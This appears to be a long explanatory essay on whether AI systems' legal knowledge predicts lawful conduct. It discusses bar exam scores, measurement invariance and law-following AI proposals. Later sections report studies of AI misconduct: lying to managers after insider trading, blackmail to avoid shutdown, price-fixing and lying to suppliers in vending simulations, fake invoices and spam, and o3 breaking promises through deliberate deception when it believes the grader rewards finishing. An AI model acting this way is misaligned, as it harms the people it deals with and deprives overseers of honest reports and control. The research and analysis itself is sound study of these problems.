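1. The AI system scores well on legal tests.
2. People who score well on legal tests break the law less often.
3. The system resembles people in whatever produces that link.
4. So the system will probably act lawfully.

The first premise is true of many current systems, but the second holds only weakly for lawyers. In California, exam history accounted for about 2% of the variation in discipline.

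The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A link found in one group carries over to another only if whatever produces it is present there too. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. It doesn't predict reading ability among adults, whose feet have stopped growing.

Legal scores barely predict conduct in people, but inferring the same about AI systems also requires the third premise. The correlation among lawyers is weak partly because few lawyers face discipline and because their chance of facing it depends on where they work, and neither reason necessarily applies to AI.

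The link between legal knowledge and conduct could be much stronger in AI systems than in humans. In the recognition model, k is the chance of recognising a rule, and a and b are the violation rates without and with recognition. Suppose developers learned to build systems that nearly always obey the rules they recognise, so that b is 2%, while a is 40%. A system with k = 0.6 would break the rule 17.2% of the time, and one with k = 0.95 would break it 3.9% of the time. A legal test that measured k would then predict conduct very well, even though such tests predict it poorly in lawyers.

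The human findings undermine the assumption that knowing the law automatically leads to obeying it. But without evidence for the third premise, they can't support an estimate for AI systems in either direction.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In the best-known comparison between an AI system and human exam candidates, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that its new language model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

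In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) argued that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile was too high. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the reported figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed in July. On the July chart, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that, among people taking the exam for the first time, GPT-4 would be at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

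About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is therefore:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of this group. (The article's abstract gives the overall figure as 48 rather than 45.)

Martínez also checked the score itself. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, close to the 75.7% the original researchers found. The essay mark of 140 out of 200 is less certain. The original graders had no official marking guide or training in marking the exam, and they compared GPT-4's essays with good Maryland answers whose marks were unpublished. Still, with 158 points from the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar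 or so-so?*.

Newer models have made the dispute largely historical. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026), a press release from a company that sells legal AI, reports that three general-purpose models answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 multiple-choice bar questions correctly. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top human scores on all four multiple-choice law exams tested in India. But on a written paper about legal practice and procedure, five graders gave it an average of 68.4 marks, compared with 81.6 for the human candidate.

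Neither side of the GPT-4 dispute measured conduct. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, which is equivalent to 1490 on California's 2000-point scale. For a California lawyer with that score, Anderson and Muller's formula gives a 6% chance of professional discipline within 35 years. Although the calculation is correct, the result is meaningless for GPT-4, because it has no licence to lose and no client account to steal from.

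### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI, because test makers choose and check their questions using people's answers, and nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing for a language model. They compare a model's score to the number a heart rate monitor might show on a robot arm, which has no pulse.

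Their main requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. In a simple version, a candidate's mark on question i is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, λᵢ is how strongly the mark depends on ability, and εᵢ is everything else, including luck. The test is invariant if people and AI systems with the same ability have the same distribution of marks.

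Suppose a bar exam question about mortgages appeared word for word, with its answer, in a model's training data. The model may answer it correctly but be unable to solve a slightly different problem, in which case λᵢ is close to zero for the model, though it may be high for candidates who have never seen the question. If an exam contains many such questions, a model and a graduate with the same total score could differ greatly in legal ability.

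Sühr and colleagues worry that people will wrongly treat exam results as a certificate. They mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. They also consider the opposing view, which they attribute to Moritz Hardt, that shared tests have driven progress in AI by ranking models reliably. They agree that tests can rank models trained on the same data, but they do not accept that this justifies comparing models with people.

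Measurement invariance would strengthen the first premise of the optimistic inference, since a high score would then reflect real legal ability. It wouldn't establish the third premise, because a psychopathic prisoner and a judge might have equal legal ability, measured perfectly, and behave very differently.

#### A human link that was missing in AI

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether some links between people's test answers and their conduct also exist in AI. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

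The models' questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Unlike people's scores, however, the models' scores had either weak positive correlations with conduct or negative ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which can count against women who apply for senior jobs.

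This is direct evidence that a link between test scores and conduct found in humans can be missing in AI, but it doesn't show that the link between legal knowledge and lawful conduct is missing. The questionnaires asked for opinions, and developers train models to reject openly sexist statements, which would lower the scores without necessarily changing the letters. A law exam has right answers, so this problem is less likely to affect it. Some models also answered erratically. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, one model gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions. Only 16 models completed the tasks, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

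### Why people obey the law

Fear of punishment, concern for reputation, habit and social norms help explain why people comply with the law. AI systems may lack some of these reasons.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer rather than just answering questions, have no fear of being held personally liable. In one example, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but not an AI agent acting as warden, because the statute applies only to a "person". He can't sue the state either, because it is immune in the example.

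Punishment could still influence an AI agent indirectly, through the person or company it works for. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and treats the law only as a source of possible trouble for that user. They compare it to American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. Legal knowledge would make a henchman better at judging which violations the authorities will miss, much as Chinese lawyers knew which payments would leave a trace.

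Norms are the best reason to expect some resemblance between AI and people. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of ideas about what decent people do, so it might pick up the norms that lead most people to comply with laws they have never read. But the same writing includes crime novels and advice on hiding income, and developers then train the model further in ways that have no close parallel in a person's upbringing. The findings about habit and reputation are harder to apply to a model, because it hasn't worked alongside the same colleagues every day, as the Chinese builders had.

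### What a legal score reflects

A good bar exam result usually means that someone studied hard, and often that they could afford to. If diligence or money, rather than legal knowledge, explains why lawyers with higher scores are disciplined less often, a model can match a lawyer's score without having what improved the lawyer's conduct.

A model's score depends mainly on its training data and on how someone runs the test. Martínez notes that the exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for GPT-4, because the model stores so much of its training text. The prompt also affected GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice questions, which rose from 70.9% with a bare request to 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples.

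*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a small model for Japanese law, shows how much of a score can come from such methods. Running the model several times and taking its most common answer added 10 to 15 points on the Japanese bar exam. Further training on 150 of its own answers to earlier exam papers added 3 to 8 points per run. A student who gains 15 points has probably studied more, and may be more diligent in other ways. But taking the most common answer doesn't change the model, so it can't have made the model more inclined to obey the law.

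Total scores can also hide gaps in knowledge. The Japanese system earned 87% of the points for civil law and 80% for criminal law, but only 49% for constitutional law. A government office considering the system would learn little from its total score about how often it would recognise a constitutional problem.

### A few related models with similar scores

Anderson and Muller could study more than 100,000 California lawyers, each with their own upbringing and career. A researcher needs about 350 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, roughly the size of the link in California. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 AI models on one public leaderboard, but many of them are modified versions of a few base models. If 50 companies adapt the same base model, the resulting models may share its legal knowledge and its faults, in which case they should not be counted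 as 50 independent cases.

The best models also have almost the same scores. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top eleven models scored between 86.86% and 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). Their standard deviation is about 0.65 points. Suppose that scores across all models had a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.30 with lawful conduct (both figures are invented). The formula for range restriction then gives a correlation among the top eleven of:

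0.30 × 0.065 / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.065²) ≈ 0.02

A company choosing between these models would learn almost nothing about their conduct from the scores, even if the scores were informative across all models.

Harder tests separate models better. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* covers longer legal tasks and passes a model on a task only if its work meets every requirement. The best model passed 7.1% of the tasks and the weakest of the five named models passed 0.8%, though newer models have done better. But the gap between the top models can be small on realistic work too. In Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026), the top ten scored between 73.2% and 78.7% on tasks that junior lawyers do at large firms.

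Newer models don't always have more legal knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B on law school exams at the University of Maryland. A year later, GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. A developer can change its models' behavior a great deal in a year while their exam results stay the same.

Researchers can run the same AI model thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a lawyer. So they don't have to infer the model's conduct from a correlation across models.

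### Training knowledge and conduct

Law schools teach legal knowledge but can do little about their students' characters, whereas an AI developer can train a model to know the law, to obey it, or both. As examples of training for lawful conduct, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude, which included choosing responses less associated with illegal activity, and a 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, which required them to comply with applicable laws. They say it is unclear how well the models do so.

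If the largest developers train their models in both legal knowledge and lawful conduct, those models will score high on legal exams and behave relatively lawfully, while models from small developers may do worse on both. Exam scores would then correlate with lawful conduct, but the developer's budget would be a confounder because it affects both. The correlation would be misleading for a model that someone had trained on thousands of bar exam questions and then trained again to stop refusing unlawful requests.

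The table applies the recognition model to four invented systems, all with a violation rate of 40% when they don't recognise the rule.

| System | Recognises the rule (k) | Breaks a rule it recognises (b) | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little law, trained to obey it | 60% | 2% | 17.2% |
| Knows the law well, trained to obey it | 95% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Knows little law, serves its user at any cost | 60% | 45% | 43.0% |
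| Knows the law well, serves its user at any cost | 95% | 45% | 44.8% |

A legal test could distinguish the systems that know the law well from those that don't, but it couldn't identify which of the two knowledgeable systems breaks the law more than ten times as often, because it measures nothing related to b.

Even k can be only partly measured by a legal test, because an agent at work has to notice legal issues that nobody has mentioned, perhaps while booking travel for an official or copying a customer database.

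### Legal knowledge as a precondition

The table also shows that raising legal knowledge (k) from 60% to 95% cuts violations by more than three-quarters in systems trained to obey the law, but slightly increases them in systems that put serving their users above everything else.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They call legal reasoning "a crucial ingredient" of this proposal. Such an agent has to work out whether an order is lawful. An agent that couldn't do this would have to ask a human lawyer every time a legal question came up, which would make it slow and expensive to use.

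Under older proposals for law-abiding machines, programmers would have had to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models make this unnecessary because they can read statutes and court decisions directly. When they wrote, GPT-4 had applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time in one evaluation, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Their argument relied on models continuing to improve, and the 2026 exam results largely support that assumption.

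AI systems, like the Chinese builders, can comply with some laws without knowing them. An AI agent trained not to hurt people would comply with most of the law on assault without consulting it. But an agent couldn't learn from general training in decency which goods need an export licence or when a company must report a data breach, so an agent that doesn't know rules like these can comply with them only by luck.

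O'Keefe and colleagues also think that knowing the law is not enough. They argue that AI agents will not follow the law by default. Developers can't yet reliably make agents do what their users intend, so an agent may break the law even when its user is honest. If developers solve that problem, agents will still break the law when dishonest users tell them to. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to train agents to obey the law as a separate goal, which they call law-alignment.

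Proponents of law-following AI compare it with how the law treats companies. A US state can fine a company after it breaks the law, but it also grants charters only for lawful purposes, makes directors responsible for watching for violations, and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal also relies on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

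One difficulty is deciding what counts as a violation by an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that conduct that is harmless from one person may be harmful when AI agents engage in it at great speed and scale. For example, a market may easily handle one trader changing an order, but not a million agents each doing so every second. An agent could therefore comply with laws written for people and still cause the harm those laws were meant to prevent.

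O'Keefe and colleagues suggest judging compliance in some cases by the act alone, without regard to intent. An agent that never makes a false statement to get someone's property complies with the law against doing so, whatever its internal states. This would give researchers violations to count, which they need because no licensing body keeps discipline records for AI.

The proposal now belongs to a research field that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it. A bar exam can't provide that assurance because candidates taking it are never told to break the law.

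## How AI systems that know a rule behave

Researchers have tested AI systems more directly by putting them in situations where breaking a rule would help them reach a goal. In several of these tests, a system broke a rule it had just described correctly.

### Naming the offence and committing it

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for an invented company and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

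In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which AI agents face fictional ethical dilemmas at work. In one scenario, the agent learns that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

Ignorance does not explain this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the reasoning that models wrote before acting. One model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and concluded that its goal of serving American interests was important enough to justify going ahead. Feldman described people doing much the same with vague rules. It is hard to tell whether the model broke a rule it accepted or found a reason to think the rule didn't quite apply.

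### Price-fixing in a vending business

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has examined conduct that a specific law forbids. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending test reported in August 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed setting minimum prices or dividing up the products. GPT-5.6 Sol also suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Under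 US law, agreeing to fix prices is itself the offence, so a seller who then undercuts the others has still broken the law.

Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned, like Holmes's "bad man", that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. The agents could report problems to their management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so they had good reason to expect no punishment. A simulation in which management sometimes acted on the reports would better show how the same models behave under supervision.

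Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three newer models. The table compares them with Opus 5.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Price-fixing with competitors | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No, in four games | Yes |

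Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time. Those refusals are better evidence that the model itself had changed than the comparison with Opus 5's games. All six cases of price-fixing in the two Claude models' ten games occurred in Opus 5's games, which would happen by chance only once in 210 times if the games were otherwise alike. But Opus 5.5 faced different competitors, so it may have had fewer willing partners for a cartel.

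Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run it was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the lower price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or if its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. This excludes most honest mistakes. Researchers who watched police searches had no comparable way to tell what the officers believed.

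These lies are weaker evidence of lawbreaking than the cartels are, because price fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, while a false quote in a negotiation is fraud only in some circumstances.

Two days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Both findings can be correct, because a model's average over 2,000 scenarios can improve while it still behaves badly in a few of them. A company that wants an agent to negotiate should therefore test it on negotiation.

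Conduct didn't improve steadily across earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and found no case of it deceiving anyone. But in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June 2026, Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price-fixing, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 then fixed prices in every game, and Opus 5.5 in none. These models very likely all knew that price-fixing is illegal, so something other than legal knowledge must explain most of the change in conduct between June and September.

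The need to make money doesn't fully explain the misconduct either. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models. It also earned much less, but that was partly because it fell for scams. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned an average of $15,515, the most of any model.

### Agents with real money and real victims

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a real-world experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The company cancelled the invoices immediately, and none of the models earned any revenue. Almost all of them were inactive most of the time.

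Real people received these invoices, so the experiment is good evidence that misconduct isn't confined to fictional settings. It is weaker evidence that the models broke rules they knew, because it recorded their conduct without testing their knowledge, although Qwen could almost certainly have answered an exam question about billing for work that nobody did.

Agents can also break the law because they don't notice that it applies. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents complete a purchase when the website hides its illicit context. An agent that unknowingly buys something illegal has failed at issue recognition, like the Copenhagen cyclist reading a map on her phone, and better legal knowledge might help it. In the paper's simulated businesses, which often went bankrupt, financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose. Some of the options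 open to a struggling business were harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. An agent that turns to the dark web because it is losing money may already recognise the rule, so better legal knowledge probably wouldn't help.

Some incidents occurred outside experiments on lawbreaking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Lawyers' discipline records can at least be compared with the known number of lawyers, but these reports can't be turned into a violation rate because nobody has counted how often AI agents had the same opportunity and did nothing wrong.

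### What a staged test can show

A staged test can show that a system sometimes breaks a rule it understands. Researchers can also use one to compare two versions of a system under the same conditions, or to measure the effect of changing one detail. But a staged test can't show how often the system would break the rule in ordinary use. The 96% figure for Opus 4 comes from a fictional scenario in which the agent had a strong goal, a threat to that goal and compromising information about the person responsible, a combination few AI office assistants will ever face.

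A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail test was to have vivid results to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable aim, but a scenario chosen for its impact is unlikely to be typical.

Models may also misbehave because they treat the scenario as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction writer might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the model's knowledge was the same under either name.

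Other models behave better because they recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found examples of models that did what the user wanted because they had inferred that the test would reward it. Rates from staged tests can therefore be too high or too low. Researchers who observe police officers on patrol face a similar problem, because officers may behave differently when watched.

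### Changing conduct without changing knowledge

Training a model on material unrelated to law can greatly change its conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

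Training on insecure code taught the model nothing about law or ethics, so it presumably knew as much about both as before. A model trained on examples in which users explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class did not become hostile, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The hostile model seems to have picked up something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code. Police recruits may pick up their instructors' attitudes in a similar way.

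#### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues examined whether a model's conduct depends on what it believes will be rewarded. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that tries to get a high score usually acts just like one that tries to do what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To distinguish these motives, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader's criteria conflicted with the developers' wishes.

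The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion at any cost and OpenAI's leaders as insisting on honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

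| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by 68 in the late version. The underlying percentages each come from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the increase.

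The late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. When both versions believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke 9% of its promises and the early version broke 24%. An examiner who tested them only under that belief would conclude that the late version was more trustworthy, and would be badly wrong if it then did a job where it thought only results counted.

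Not knowing the rule can't explain the broken promises either. In one example, chosen because it was striking, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out. In the recognition model, k stayed the same while b, the violation rate among those who recognise the rule, rose from 9% to 87%.

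The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and an invented EU law that required programmers to follow style rules, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more often with the grader over the law, and also over users and OpenAI's leaders. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions weren't just responding more strongly to whatever they had read. The researchers expected the invented law to carry little weight, however, so the result is weak evidence of how o3 would treat a real law against fraud.

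These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not apply directly to the model OpenAI released. The effect also differed between models. When researchers trained other models to cheat on programming tests, the average effect of beliefs about the grader on their choice of code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

People also respond to whoever judges their work, as New York police officers did when they had to explain their stops to supervisors. But none of the human studies found a change close to 78 points. An officer's habits, colleagues and reputation stay the same when the paperwork changes, while researchers can give a copy of a model a new belief without changing the rest of its training.

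### Teaching principles instead of cases

If training can make a model's conduct worse, better training might improve it. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring its average rate of misconduct across three staged tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
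| Stories like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar stories, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of stories with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good conduct in very similar situations reduced misconduct by only about a third. Adding the reasons for that conduct had a much larger effect. Advice on ethical dilemmas worked as well as stories with reasons and used about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

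The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Training on advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, and it made the test less useful as a warning, because the model could pass and remain just as likely to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained only two of its released models on such cases, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the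 agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is somewhat weaker evidence of good conduct, because that model had trained on very similar cases.

#### Learning the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This is unusually direct evidence that knowledge of rules can predict conduct in AI.

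A correlation between how well models remember their constitution and how well they behave is not good evidence that the knowledge caused the conduct. Models trained on more documents may have both remembered more and behaved better, which would make the amount of training a confounder. Later reinforcement learning improved the models' memory of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values. Adding about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misconduct further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A story about an AI that stays calm with an angry customer contains no rule against blackmail, so rule knowledge can't be the only reason these models improved.

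The human evidence on teaching is similarly mixed. The English police training improved officers' survey answers more clearly than their searches, much as training on test-like cases improved Claude's test results but not its audit results. Teaching seems to have had wider effects when it conveyed what kind of conduct was acceptable, both for Claude and for the investment advisers whose exam had more ethics content. The amounts of teaching are hardly comparable, though. Claude was trained on three million tokens, more than most people read in a year, while the students who bought less meat had taken a single class on the subject.

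#### How far the improvement spreads

Other researchers at Anthropic had more success with training aimed at specific failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattering users. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, including on a test the agents had not trained for and in longer audits, and also worked on larger models. These findings may be compatible with the results for Claude Sonnet 4, because the agents worked on one problem at a time. They used several tests for each problem, so a method that reduced deception had to work on more than one kind of lie, but it could do that without making the model less likely to commit sabotage.

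Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise further than others, but do not claim to have solved the problem. Most of their experiments used small or medium-sized models, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

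Andon Labs' results support Lindsey's view. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their techniques on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Those models include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Both had perfect scores on the blackmail test, but Andon Labs found that they deceived others to make more money in the vending simulation.
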